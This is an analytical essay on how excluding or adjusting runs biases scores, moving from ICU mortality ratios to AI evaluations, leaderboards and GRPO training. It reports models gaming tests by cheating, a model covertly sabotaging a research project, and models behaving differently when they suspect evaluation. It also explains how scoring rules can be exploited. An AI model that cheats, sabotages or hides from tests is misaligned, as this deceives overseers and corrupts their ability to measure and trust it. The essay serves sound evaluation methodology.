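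Adding treatment limits to the model moved 38 of the 162 units (23.5%) to a different quarter of the ranking. Thirteen either became or stopped being outliers. The standardized mortality ratio fell from 1.013 to 0.876 in the fifth of units that limited treatment most, and rose from 0.984 to 1.027 in the fifth that limited it least.

If the orders mainly reflect patients' wishes, these changes are an improvement. Patients who decline resuscitation are more likely to die, and a unit shouldn't get a worse rating for respecting their decision. Another severity score, the Mortality Probability Admission Model, already includes resuscitation status at admission.

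If the orders partly reflect what the unit did, the adjustment may hide bad care. A unit that treats patients badly on the first day may then have more patients for whom further treatment seems pointless, and their orders raise the unit's expected deaths. Staff can also influence the number of orders without doing anything wrong. Nyambod and colleagues cite a randomized trial in which early consultations with palliative care specialists more than doubled the share of patients who moved to such orders. The extra orders were not necessarily against patients' interests.

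Nyambod and colleagues also ran an unplanned analysis that counted only orders from before admission or from the first four hours in the unit, when the unit had had little time to affect the patient's condition. When they treated later orders as full treatment, 16 units changed quarter, down from 38. More than half of the reclassification therefore depends on later orders, which the unit's own care could more easily have influenced.

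An early order may also depend on the unit. After weighting, the units with the most treatment limits recorded early ones 3.53 times as often as the units with the fewest, but later ones only 2.20 times as often. Doctors in some units may routinely ask about resuscitation in the first hour. Patients' preferences may also differ between regions, and some units may keep better records. The study groups orders from before admission with those from the first four hours, so it can't separate patients who arrived with a decision from those who made one after talking to the unit's staff.

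Excluding patients doesn't avoid the problem. When Nyambod and colleagues left out everyone with a treatment limit, 46 units changed quarter. When they left out only the 878 patients on comfort care, 18 units did. A rule like this would let a unit remove a likely death from its ratio by writing an order, as the palliative code does in Canada. Restricting the exclusion to comfort-care orders from the first four hours would make this harder, but most comfort-care orders come later. The restricted exclusion would affect only 187 patients and change the quarter of six units.

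Nyambod and colleagues say that their study doesn't settle whether to adjust for treatment limits. More records of the same kind wouldn't settle it either, because they don't show why each patient had an order to limit treatment. They suggest publishing each unit's rate of treatment limits alongside its mortality ratio. An evaluator could also publish the ratio with and without the adjustment, so readers can see which units' rankings depend on it.

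## AI evaluations that leave out runs because of what the model did

A hospital that labels dying patients as palliative can remove their deaths from its mortality ratio. An AI model can affect its own score in the same way if the evaluator discards runs (single attempts at a task) because of how the model behaved in them. Evaluators discard runs because the model cheated, got the answer wrong, declined to answer or said that it was being tested. This is also a difficulty adjustment, because it changes the mix of tasks behind the score, and the model's behaviour determines which tasks remain.

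### Counting the runs in which a model cheated

Suppose a model attempts 100 hard tasks. It solves 20 honestly, fails 40 honestly and cheats on the other 40, each time in a way that the automatic checker accepts. The evaluator notices all 40 cases and has to decide how to count them:

| Runs with cheating count as | Successes | Runs counted | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 20 | 100 | 20% |
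| Nothing (dropped) | 20 | 60 | 33% |
| Successes | 60 | 100 | 60% |

Dropping a run has the same effect on the score as giving it the average result of the remaining runs. An evaluator who drops the 40 runs in effect assumes that the model would have solved a third of those tasks without cheating. That may be about right if the model cheats at random, but 33% is too high if it cheats mainly when it is stuck.

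Suppose another model can also solve only 20 of the tasks but cheats whenever it would otherwise fail. The evaluator drops the 80 runs in which it cheated, and the model scores 20 out of 20, or 100%. Training on this score would teach a model to cheat on everything it can't do. If cheating counts as failure, the same model scores 20%. Even then, a model that gets caught does no worse than one that fails honestly, so even a small chance of escaping detection means that cheating raises its expected score.

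Imperfect detection also affects the other scores. If the evaluator overlooks ten of the 40 runs with cheating, those ten count as honest successes. The score rises from 20% to 30% if the evaluator counts runs with detected cheating as failures, and from 33% to 43% if the evaluator drops them.

The 20% figure is useful to a customer who wants to know how often the model finishes a job within the rules. It may understate what the model can do, because the model might have solved some of the 40 tasks if it hadn't cheated on them. The 60% figure is the rate at which the model satisfies the checker. The share of tasks the model could solve without cheating is between 20% and 60%, and these results aren't enough to narrow that range.

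### METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol

METR, an independent non-profit that tests AI systems, faced this choice in June 2026 when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It was trying to measure the model's 50% time horizon, which is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The test used over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, according to *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, an article in the AI news publication Transformer.

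METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a flaw in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. It detected more of this from GPT-5.6 Sol than from any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. The estimate therefore depended heavily on how METR counted those runs:

| Runs with cheating count as | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
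| Failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Nothing (dropped) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | over 270 hours | – |

METR doesn't consider any of these numbers a robust measurement of the model's capabilities. The 11.3-hour estimate depends on how much of the cheating METR detected, and on treating the model as unable to do any task on which it cheated. The estimate of over 270 hours is far outside the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable.

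Dropping the runs left METR with no data for several of its informative long tasks. The time horizon is the task length at which the success curve falls to 50%. Without results on long tasks, the evaluator has to extend the curve from shorter ones, where a strong model mostly succeeds, so a few results can move the 50% point a long way. The upper end of the interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. Intervals like this normally cover only random error, so even this one probably doesn't allow for the chance that the model cheated on the tasks it found hardest.

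METR also believes that the prompts and the exact wording of the task instructions can influence how often a model cheats. If an evaluator drops runs in which the model cheated, changing the wording can change which tasks count towards the score, even if the model's capability hasn't changed.

METR instead based its conclusion about GPT-5.6 Sol on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This evidence suggested that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. Using other evidence is a sensible response to a failed measurement, though some of it came from the model's developer. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication, but METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result.

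### Reasoning tests that use only correct answers

Many models write out a chain of thought, a series of reasoning steps, before they answer. Researchers call the chain faithful if it reflects how the model arrived at the answer. One test is to change a step and see whether the answer changes as it should. Some published analyses of chains of thought include only the questions the model answered correctly, perhaps because reasoning that led to a wrong answer is harder to interpret.

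Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, work out how this restriction changes the result. Let C be 1 if the model answers the original question correctly and 0 if it doesn't. Let A be 1 if the model gives the correct new answer after the change, and 0 otherwise. The faithfulness rate over all questions is the average of A, written E[A]. The rate over correctly answered questions is E[AC]/E[C], because the product AC is 1 only when both are 1. The covariance of A and C is, by definition, E[AC] − E[A]E[C]. Dividing it by E[C] gives the rate over correctly answered questions minus the rate over all questions. Since the average of C is the probability that C is 1, this means that

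$$\text{gap} = \frac{\text{Cov}(A,C)}{P(C=1)}$$

The result follows from algebra and requires no causal assumptions. The gap is zero if A and C are uncorrelated, or if the model answers every question correctly, so that the evaluator drops nothing. For a given covariance, the gap grows as the evaluator keeps a smaller share of the questions.

The formula works for any exclusion if C is 1 for the runs the evaluator keeps. In the cheating example, with A as honest success, it gives (0.20 − 0.20 × 0.60)/0.60 ≈ 0.13, which is the difference between 20% and 33%.

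Pan and Pan measured the gap in practice using arithmetic problems made of linked operations on whole numbers. They replaced one intermediate value with a new number and had a program calculate the correct answer, so they could score every problem, including those the model had originally got wrong. They tested four deployments (models as a particular service provides them) that made a substantial number of mistakes. The gaps in the table are calculated from unrounded rates.

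| Deployment | Problems | Original answer correct | Faithfulness, all problems | Faithfulness, correct answers only | Gap in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 100 | 79.0% | 44.0% | 45.6% | +1.6 | −3.4 to +6.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 200 | 66.5% | 55.5% | 57.9% | +2.4 | −2.6 to +7.2 |
| GLM-5.3 | 1,000 | 51.5% | 50.7% | 58.1% | +7.4 | +4.3 to +10.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 300 | 48.3% | 52.7% | 58.6% | +6.0 | +0.2 to +11.8 |

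GLM-5.3 answered 515 of the 1,000 original problems correctly and passed the faithfulness test on 299 of those. It also passed on 208 of the other 485. An evaluator who looked only at correct answers would miss those 208 passes.

The gap is positive in all four deployments, but only GLM-5.3 provides strong evidence on its own. The intervals for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro include zero, and the one for DeepSeek-V4-Flash barely excludes it. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has the highest rate over all problems but only the third highest over correct answers. These differences are small enough to be due to chance. Pan and Pan construct a hypothetical case in which counting only correct answers clearly reverses a ranking. One model is faithful on 45% of all problems and the other on 70%, but their rates on correct answers are 50% and 31%.

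Difficulty is an obvious explanation for the gap. If hard problems make a model more likely to get both the original and the changed version wrong, then keeping only the correct answers leaves easier problems. Pan and Pan grouped the problems by D, the number of operations that they could have edited, and split the covariance into two parts:

$$\text{Cov}(A,C) = \text{Cov}\big(E[A \mid D],\, E[C \mid D]\big) + E\big[\text{Cov}(A,C \mid D)\big]$$

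The part between groups is positive if the groups with more correct answers also have higher faithfulness. For GLM-5.3, it accounts for 3.15 of the 7.36 points, or 42.8% (95% interval 26.8% to 69.1%). The other 4.21 points come from problems with the same number of operations. Pan and Pan don't attribute them to any cause.

Even the 42.8% reflects only an association with one rough measure of difficulty, the number of operations in a problem. GLM-5.3 passed the faithfulness test on 32.0% of the problems with seven operations but on 55.3% of those with 11, so more operations don't reliably make a problem harder. When Pan and Pan instead grouped the problems by how far the edit moved the correct answer, the share fell to 26.6%.

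Shortcuts might explain some of the rest. The problems came with a suggested answer that was often correct, which a model could copy without doing the calculation. Correctness would then be a collider, because it would depend on both whether the model used its written reasoning and whether it had a shortcut. Pan and Pan's detector found no shortcuts in the main runs, but it can't detect when a model copies a correct suggestion without saying so.

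There is little reason to expect a seven-point gap elsewhere. In this experiment, the model received the changed problem as a separate task, so the faithfulness test was close to a second arithmetic test, and it isn't surprising that success on the two went together. Pan and Pan also had no usable results from other kinds of problem on which the models made many mistakes, and they didn't test questions in ordinary language.

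### Accuracy among attempted questions

When accuracy is calculated only over attempted questions, a model affects which questions count by declining some of them. Answering one more question raises this accuracy, on average, only if the model's chance of being right is higher than its current accuracy. A model maximizing this accuracy would therefore answer only the questions it was most confident about.

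For example, suppose a model has a 90% chance of being right on each of 50 easy questions and a 30% chance on each of 50 hard ones. The table shows its average results if it answers everything, if it declines the hard questions, and if it answers only ten easy ones:

| Questions answered | Accuracy among attempted | Accuracy over all 100 | F-score | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 60% | 60% | 60% | 20 |
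| 50 easy | 90% | 45% | 60% | 40 |
| 10 easy | 90% | 9% | 16% | 8 |

Accuracy among attempted questions can be the same for a model that answers half of the questions and one that answers a tenth. Accuracy over all questions instead rewards guessing, even when the guess is unlikely to be right.

Factuality benchmarks are designed to balance the two rates. SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that OpenAI released in 2024, reports both and combines them in an F-score, their harmonic mean. With n questions, a attempts and c correct answers, the F-score is 2c/(n + a). One more attempt raises it on average if the chance of being right is more than half the current score. That threshold is 30% in the example, which is why declining the hard questions doesn't change the F-score. A weaker model has a lower threshold, so the F-score gives it more incentive to guess.

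AA-Omniscience, a 2025 benchmark from the company Artificial Analysis, penalizes wrong answers but not declining to answer. If a correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses k points and declining earns zero, answering raises the expected score when the chance of being right is above k/(1 + k). That threshold is 50% for a one-point penalty and 75% for a three-point penalty. The right penalty depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. This scoring also counts every question, so a model can't raise its score by declining questions that it would probably have got right.

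### Runs in which the model says it is being tested

Evaluators also test how models behave when they have a chance to do harm, such as by secretly sabotaging a project. Models sometimes remark in their reasoning that the situation looks like a test, which researchers call verbalized evaluation awareness. This is a problem because evaluators want to know what the model would do in real use. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found in experiments with OpenAI's o3 that reasoning about being evaluated made the model take fewer covert actions.

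This suggests leaving out the runs in which a model says that it is being tested. But the scenarios that make a model suspicious may also be the ones most likely to tempt it. Suppose an evaluator runs 60 ordinary scenarios and 40 extreme ones. In real use, the model would misbehave in 5% of the ordinary situations and 50% of the extreme ones, which comes to 23 out of 100. In the test, it says that it suspects an evaluation in 30 of the extreme scenarios. The measured rate of misbehaviour depends on what the suspicion does:

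| Effect of suspicion | All runs | Without the 30 suspicious runs | Real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| It prevents all misbehaviour | 8% | 11% | 23% |
| It has no effect | 23% | 11% | 23% |

If suspicion prevents misbehaviour, leaving out the 30 runs improves the estimate a little. If suspicion has no effect, leaving them out halves an estimate that was correct. The evaluator gets 11% in both cases and can't tell from that number whether suspicion prevents misbehaviour.

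In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for harmful behaviour in simulated workplaces and took their main case studies from runs in which the model did not say that it was in an evaluation. In one scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro covertly sabotaged a research project in 11 of 20 runs. In 12 of the runs it said that the situation might be a test, and it sabotaged the project in seven of those and in four of the other eight. Leaving out the 12 runs would lower the sabotage rate from 55% to 50%, but this change means little with only eight runs left.

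Lynch and colleagues kept all 20 runs in their frequency estimate and used the selection only to choose which transcript to describe in detail. This is reasonable, because one transcript is enough to show that a model can sabotage a project without saying that it suspects a test. They acknowledge that the transcript is far from enough to rule out suspicion that the model doesn't express.

Excluding these runs can also distort comparisons between models. Apollo Research compared an early and a late version of a model from one of OpenAI's experimental training runs, and found that the share of runs in which the model explicitly reasoned about being evaluated rose from 2.0% to 20.6%. An evaluator who left those runs out would compare 98% of the early version's runs with about 79% of the late version's.

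A model may also suspect a test and not mention it. Transformer reports that GPT-5.6 Sol was much less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.5, to say that it was being tested. OpenAI cautioned that the model might have been less aware of tests or less likely to reveal its awareness. In the example above, if suspicion prevents misbehaviour but the model doesn't mention its suspicion, the evaluator leaves out no runs and measures 8% instead of 11%.

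Anthropic chose not to report Claude Haiku 4.5's full results on a set of tests involving blackmail, attempted murder and framing someone for financial crimes, because the model had often said that it was being tested. The software developer Simon Willison quotes this explanation from the model's system card, the developer's published report on its tests. The tests were many similar versions of three scenarios, so Anthropic expected the model to be aware of the testing even in runs where it didn't mention it. If so, dropping only the runs where it did would have left the same problem in the rest.

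*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue any alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model so often said it was being evaluated that the results were unreliable. Withholding a result is more honest than publishing a misleading one, but it also lets a model avoid assessment by voicing suspicion often enough.

Some evaluation software drops conversations before the evaluator sees a result. In Petri, a testing tool from Anthropic, an AI model called the auditor plays the users and simulates the tools that the tested model works with. The auditor can also return to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else, and it often does this when the tested model refuses or says that it is being tested. So one scenario can produce several branches.

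Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) counted such results in three ways in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, a report from Britain's AI Security Institute. If a model mentions a test in the first two branches of a scenario but not in the third and last, the scenario's rate is zero if only the last branch counts, 100% if any branch is enough, and 67% as an average over branches. The last branch shows how well the auditor can avoid raising suspicion, but it understates how often the model became suspicious along the way. The auditor may also have just failed to notice the model's suspicion in that branch, though Souly and colleagues expected this to be a minor effect.

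Evaluators can avoid some of these exclusions by making the tests harder to recognize. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) rewrote the scenarios and added a filter that makes the auditor redo implausible messages. For Claude models, the two changes together reduced evaluation awareness by a median of 47.3%. But some models then missed the opportunity to misbehave, because it came later and among more routine material. Those runs count as good behaviour, although they provide no evidence of what the model would have done if it had noticed the opportunity.

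Instead of excluding runs, evaluators can suppress the model's awareness that it is being tested, which keeps every scenario in the comparison. When researchers did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models, according to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested*. Awareness seemed to explain only part of the model's improvement. Evaluators can also sample real conversations with an older model and have the new one write the replies. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) found that models showed about as much evaluation awareness in such simulations as in actual use, whereas the rates in traditional evaluations varied widely.

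### When the rate among the remaining runs is the right one

Some users have good reason to want a rate that leaves some runs out. Someone who reads only the answers a model chooses to give needs to know what share of those are right. A company that checks every answer and discards the wrong ones may care only about the reasoning behind the correct ones. For both, the rate among the remaining runs is unbiased, because the model's choices are part of what they want to know about.

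Some runs also can't be scored sensibly. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) measures how often models give harmful answers after various kinds of training, and leaves out answers that an AI judge rates as incoherent. Gibberish is not evidence of good or bad intentions. But suppose two models each give ten harmful answers to 100 questions, and one is always coherent while the other is coherent half the time. Leaving out the incoherent answers gives them rates of 10% and 20%, though a user would get the same number of harmful answers from both.

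Pan and Pan recommend that evaluators state which population a score describes, and also report the rate over all runs when they can estimate it. In the cheating example, "33% of the 60 runs without cheating, with 40 runs excluded" is a true statement from which a reader can recover the 20%, unlike "solves 33% of hard tasks." Reporting the excluded share would also show readers that the model with the 100% score was scored on only 20 of its 100 runs.

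A rate that leaves out some runs is unsuitable for ranking models, even if it is named correctly. If one model declines 5% of the questions and another declines 50%, their accuracies are measured on different sets of questions, and the second model's set is probably easier. Comparing the models only on questions they both answered gives them the same set, but their refusals still determine which questions are in it. To rank models, an evaluator has to decide in advance how to score refusals and runs with cheating, and then include them.

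## AI scores adjusted for answer length, style or the model's own success rate

An evaluator who keeps every answer may still adjust the scores for something the model did. When people or AI judges compare two chatbot answers, they tend to prefer the longer one with more headings and lists, so a model can rank higher on a leaderboard by writing more. Some leaderboards correct for this by controlling for length and formatting. Both are affected features, because they depend on how the model writes its answer.

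### How two leaderboards control for length

AlpacaEval is an automatic benchmark with 805 instructions. For each one, an AI judge compares the evaluated model's answer with a baseline model's answer. Both the judge and the baseline are versions of GPT-4 Turbo. The win rate is the average probability that the judge prefers the evaluated model's answer. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) show how much the win rate depends on answer length. When they asked the baseline model to give as much detail as possible, its win rate against its own ordinary answers rose from 50% to 64.3%. When they asked it to be concise, the rate fell to 22.9%.

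Their correction starts with a logistic regression that predicts the judge's choice. In slightly simplified notation, it is

$$P(\text{model wins}) = \text{logistic}\left(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi_m \tanh\frac{\ell_m - \ell_b}{s} + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\gamma_x\right)$$

The θ terms are the general strengths of model m and baseline b. In the middle term, $\ell_m$ and $\ell_b$ are the lengths of the two answers, s is the standard deviation of the difference in length, and $\phi_m$ is the weight given to length, which the regression estimates separately for each model. Because the tanh function levels off, increasing an already large difference in length has little further effect. The last term accounts for the difficulty of instruction x.

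Dubois and colleagues compute the length-controlled win rate by setting the length term to zero and averaging the predictions over all instructions. For example, suppose $\phi_m$ is 1, the other terms cancel, and the model's answer is one standard deviation longer. The regression predicts a 68% chance of winning, and the length-controlled figure is 50%. In causal terms, they treat length as a mediator and estimate the controlled direct effect at equal lengths.

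With the control for length, the baseline model's win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6% across the concise and detailed prompts. The win rate of an older version of GPT-4, whose answers were a little over half as long as the baseline's, rose from 15.8% to 30.2%, which moved it up 20 places. The correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking and that of Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on human votes, rose from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, but the increase was not statistically significant (p = 0.07).

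On Chatbot Arena, people type a prompt, read the answers of two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The ratings come from a Bradley–Terry model, a logistic regression that gives each model a strength β such that the difference in strength predicts who wins. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), a post from the group that ran the site, added the style of the answers to this regression:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \text{logistic}(\beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma \cdot Z)$$

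Z contains the differences between the two answers in their numbers of tokens (the word pieces that models read and write), headings, bold passages and lists. LMSYS divided each difference by the total for both answers, so 20 extra tokens count for much more when the other answer has 20 tokens than when it has 500. After normalization, the coefficient for length was 0.249 and the formatting coefficients were between 0.019 and 0.031. In an otherwise even match, one extra unit of normalized length therefore raised the chance of winning from 50% to about 56%.

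The style control changed some rankings a lot:

| Model | Original rank | Controlling for length | Controlling for formatting | Controlling for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Controlling for formatting alone moved all four models at least as far as controlling for length alone did, even though length had by far the largest coefficient. Long answers usually have more formatting, so each control captures part of the other's effect. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111.

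Chen, Chiang and colleagues later extended the method in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, adding emojis and emotional tone to the controlled features because newer models seemed more expressive. Arena, which now runs the leaderboard, said it planned to offer this control in every category. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a competing leaderboard that ranks models by user preferences and also controls for style.

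### What the length coefficient contains

The argument for these controls is that judges are biased. *Style Outweighs Substance* reports that AI judges' preferences did not correlate with more concrete measures of how well models behave. If a judge prefers an answer merely because it is long, a leaderboard should correct for that preference.

The closer agreement with Chatbot Arena supports this only in part. It suggests that AlpacaEval's judge favoured long answers more than people do. But Dubois and colleagues compared their results with Arena ratings without style control, and LMSYS found a few months later that Arena voters favour long answers too. Closer agreement with those voters therefore doesn't show that the corrected score measures quality better.

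The case against adjusting for length is that an answer may be longer because it contains something useful, such as a worked solution or a warning. LMSYS acknowledges this, citing a step-by-step explanation that makes an answer both longer and better. Both regressions estimate a separate strength for each model, so their estimate of the effect of length comes largely from cases where a model writes more than usual relative to its opponent. If a model writes most about the subjects it knows best, the length coefficient also includes some of the benefit of that knowledge.

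Suppose the length coefficient is 0.25, of which 0.10 comes from voters' bias, 0.10 from useful content and 0.05 from the tendency to write more about familiar subjects. (These shares are invented, and neither study estimates them.) The adjustment should subtract only the 0.10 for bias from a model whose answers are one unit longer than its rivals', but it subtracts 0.25. If the model then cuts one unit of useful material from every answer, it loses 0.20 in votes and gains 0.25 from the adjustment, so its rating rises by 0.05 even though its answers are worse. The coding agent that breaks tests gains in the same way when the allowance is too large.

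Dubois and colleagues tested a crude version of this trick. They cut nearly all of GPT-4's answers to a few characters, leaving intact only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The raw win rate was only 3.7%, but the regression attributed the losses to shortness and predicted a win rate of 25.9% at equal lengths. To counter this, they penalized large length coefficients, so that the regression attributes bad results to the model first. The penalty lowered the predicted win rate to 12.2% and made almost no difference to ordinary models.

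Truncation wouldn't have been worthwhile here, since three versions of GPT-4 on the leaderboard had length-controlled win rates between 30.2% and 38.1% without it. But the length adjustment hid much of the damage from truncation. Another method tested, which averaged the win rate over cases where the model's answer was longer and cases where it was shorter, did much worse, as truncation raised the score by 40.8 points.

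Whether to control for length also depends on what the reader wants to know. A company that will impose a length limit wants to know which model is best at that length. Most users get answers at whatever length the model produces, so for them a useful explanation should count in the model's favour and a tedious one against it. Neither leaderboard's data can separate useful explanation from tedious explanation, because no experimenter set the answer lengths.

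### Assigning length instead of adjusting for it

Han (2026), in *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model*, did assign them. Han trained the open model Qwen3.8-27B to answer in a short, plain Korean style, which cut the median answer from at least 1,329 characters to 152. Han then asked the original and retrained models about investments and checked whether they gave warnings based on Korean industry rules, such as that investors may lose their principal.

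The trained model gave far fewer warnings. In places where a rule called for a warning, one automatic detector found one 36.4% of the time for the original model and 14.0% for the trained model. With a stricter detector, the rates were 27.6% and 6.1%. The obvious explanation is that shorter answers have less room for warnings.

Han first tested this with a regression that controlled for answer length. The estimated effect of the training changed sign, suggesting that the trained model was more likely than the original to give warnings at the same length. Han rejected this result because the training had affected length. The two models' typical answers also differed so much in length that the regression probably had few answers of similar length to compare.

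In the second test, each prompt included an instruction to answer in 100, 200, 400 or 800 characters. Each model answered 192 prompts at each target length, with a high token limit so that no answer was cut off before a warning at the end. Han compared the models by requested length because comparing them by actual length would have brought back the original problem. The table shows the trained model's warning rate minus the original model's, in percentage points with 95% intervals. The first row comes from a smaller set of 48 prompts.

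| Requested length | Looser detector | Stricter detector |
|---|---|---|
| No request | −22.3 (−26.6 to −17.9) | −21.8 (−26.4 to −17.3) |
| 100 characters | −2.0 (−4.1 to 0.2) | −1.0 (−2.7 to 0.7) |
| 200 characters | +0.7 (−1.6 to 2.9) | −0.3 (−2.3 to 1.6) |
| 400 characters | −5.1 (−7.8 to −2.5) | −3.3 (−5.3 to −1.3) |
| 800 characters | −5.3 (−8.4 to −2.2) | −4.4 (−7.0 to −2.0) |

Most of the 22-point gap disappears when both models are asked for answers of the same length, though 3 to 5 points remain at the two longer targets. Han concludes that length is enough to produce most of the gap, but not that training produced it by shortening answers. An instruction to be brief may change what a model includes as well as how much it writes.

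Short answers can still include the warnings. A third version of the model, which Han had trained further to give them, beat the original model by about 60 points or more at every target length. With a target of 800 characters, its median answer had 620 characters and the original model's had 1,062. The comparison is therefore between models given the same instructions, and their answers can differ in length.

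The evidence has other weaknesses. Han never checked the detectors against human judgement, and their agreement with each other varied greatly between versions of the model. Han also can't confirm from the stored records which version produced which answers to the investment questions. The two analyses are still useful to compare, because adjusting for length reversed the sign of the effect, while assigning length only shrank it.

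Han's study also includes a score that leaves out unanswered questions. The study used ambiguous questions about social groups, for which the correct answer is "unknown". Safety training reduced stereotyped answers from 17.2% to 6.7% of these questions. But among the questions the model answered, the stereotyped share rose from 86% to 93%. Training made the model switch from "unknown" to a stereotyped answer on only 11 questions. The share rose because the model's other wrong answers fell by a larger proportion than its stereotyped ones.

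### Comparing a reward with the model's own success rate

Developers also adjust for difficulty when they train models. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its reasoning model R1, has the model write several answers to each question. Typically, a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0. The method then calculates each answer's advantage, which determines how strongly training makes that answer more or less likely:

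$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

The model's mean score on a question is its success rate, so it serves as the expected score. A correct answer counts for more if the model usually gets the question wrong.

Subtracting the mean does no harm, even though the mean includes the answer's own reward. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows that including it only rescales the result. With eight answers, a reward minus the mean of all eight is 7/8 of that reward minus the mean of the other seven. The mean of the other seven doesn't depend on the answer being scored, so it meets the condition for a harmless baseline.

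Dividing by the standard deviation changes how much each question matters. If a share p of the answers are correct, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). The last two columns of the table show the question's total weight, which is the sum of the absolute values of all eight advantages.

| Correct answers out of 8 | Advantage of each correct answer | Advantage of each wrong answer | Total weight without dividing | Total weight with dividing |
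|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 | 1.75 | 5.29 |
| 4 | 1 | −1 | 4 | 8 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 | 1.75 | 5.29 |

A single correct answer gets an advantage of about 2.6, while four correct answers get 1 each. A question the model gets right half the time still has the most weight, but it now has 1.5 times the weight of each of the other two questions instead of 2.3 times. Liu and colleagues call this a difficulty bias, because very hard and very easy questions count for more than they would if training maximized the average success rate.

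For large groups, the division changes each question's contribution to the training objective from its success rate p to 2 arcsin √p, because the derivative of that function is 1/√(p(1 − p)). Suppose an update would lower the success rate on one question from 50% to 44% and raise it on another from 2% to 6%. With the division, the first question's contribution would fall by 0.12 and the second's would rise by 0.21, so training would favour the update even though it lowers the average success rate by one percentage point.

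### Why long wrong answers get a smaller penalty

GRPO also divides each answer's advantage by the answer's length, because it averages over tokens. If a wrong answer has an advantage of −1, each token gets a penalty of 0.01 when the answer has 100 tokens, and 0.001 when it has 1,000. Training therefore discourages long wrong answers less than short ones. Among correct answers, it favours the short ones, because each of their tokens gets more credit. Dividing by length distorts training because length, unlike the group's mean reward, is part of what the model does.

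Developers had often taken longer answers as a sign that a model was learning to reason. Liu and colleagues argue that some of the added length may come from this division by answer length. They also examined five open-source implementations of PPO, an older training algorithm, and found that all five divided by answer length even though PPO's formula does not.

Their correction, Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO Done Right"), leaves out the standard deviation and replaces the answer's length with a constant, such as the maximum number of tokens. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics problems with each method. At first, answers grew longer as rewards rose under both methods. Under ordinary GRPO, answers kept growing after rewards began to level off, but Dr. GRPO largely prevented this. On five mathematics benchmarks, Dr. GRPO made wrong answers much shorter while keeping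 accuracy about the same.

Liu and colleagues also used Dr. GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter model, which scored 43.3% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition. They called this a new state of the art for a model of that size trained this way. This score isn't good evidence for the correction itself, because their training also used a particular prompt format and choice of questions.

Length figures for DeepSeek's own model are harder to interpret. In the same paper, wrong answers by DeepSeek-V3-Base averaged 1,039 characters and correct ones 621. After DeepSeek trained it into R1-Zero, the averages were 8,206 and 4,965. Wrong answers were about 1.7 times as long as correct ones both before and after training, so there is no sign that they grew disproportionately. But R1-Zero had learned to solve most of the questions that the base model got wrong. The ones it still failed were probably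 harder, and Liu and colleagues point out that hard questions need longer answers anyway.

Other researchers disagree about how much the length term matters:

- *RL in Name Only?* (2025) found the same bias, and found that a related method produced longer answers when it trained on both correct and wrong answers than when it trained on correct ones alone.
- *R²PO* (2026) reports that wrong answers grew from 281 to 295 tokens under GRPO while correct ones stayed at 212, but it used only 100 test questions.
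- *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) considers the effect minor in GRPO, because the contributions of correct and wrong answers roughly balance, but more serious in a variant called GSPO.
- *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) found that dividing by length made training unstable for one small model but not for another, whose answers to the same question varied less in length.

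The size of the effect therefore probably depends on the model and the training method. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, recommends Dr. GRPO to developers whose models' answers keep getting longer but not more accurate.

### Whether dividing by the standard deviation helps

Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, defend the other division, by the standard deviation, arguing that it sets a sensible step size for each question. Training moves the model's parameters in the direction that raises its success rate, and a large step is risky if that direction changes quickly. In their simplified setting, the direction can change quickly only on questions where success is uncertain. On questions that the model almost always gets right or almost always gets wrong, larger steps are safe, and dividing by a small standard deviation produces them.

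They prove that this can speed up training if each question has one correct answer, learning one question doesn't interfere with learning another, and the average standard deviation is below 0.4 (the maximum is 0.5). The assumption of no interference held fairly well at the start of their experiments and less well later.

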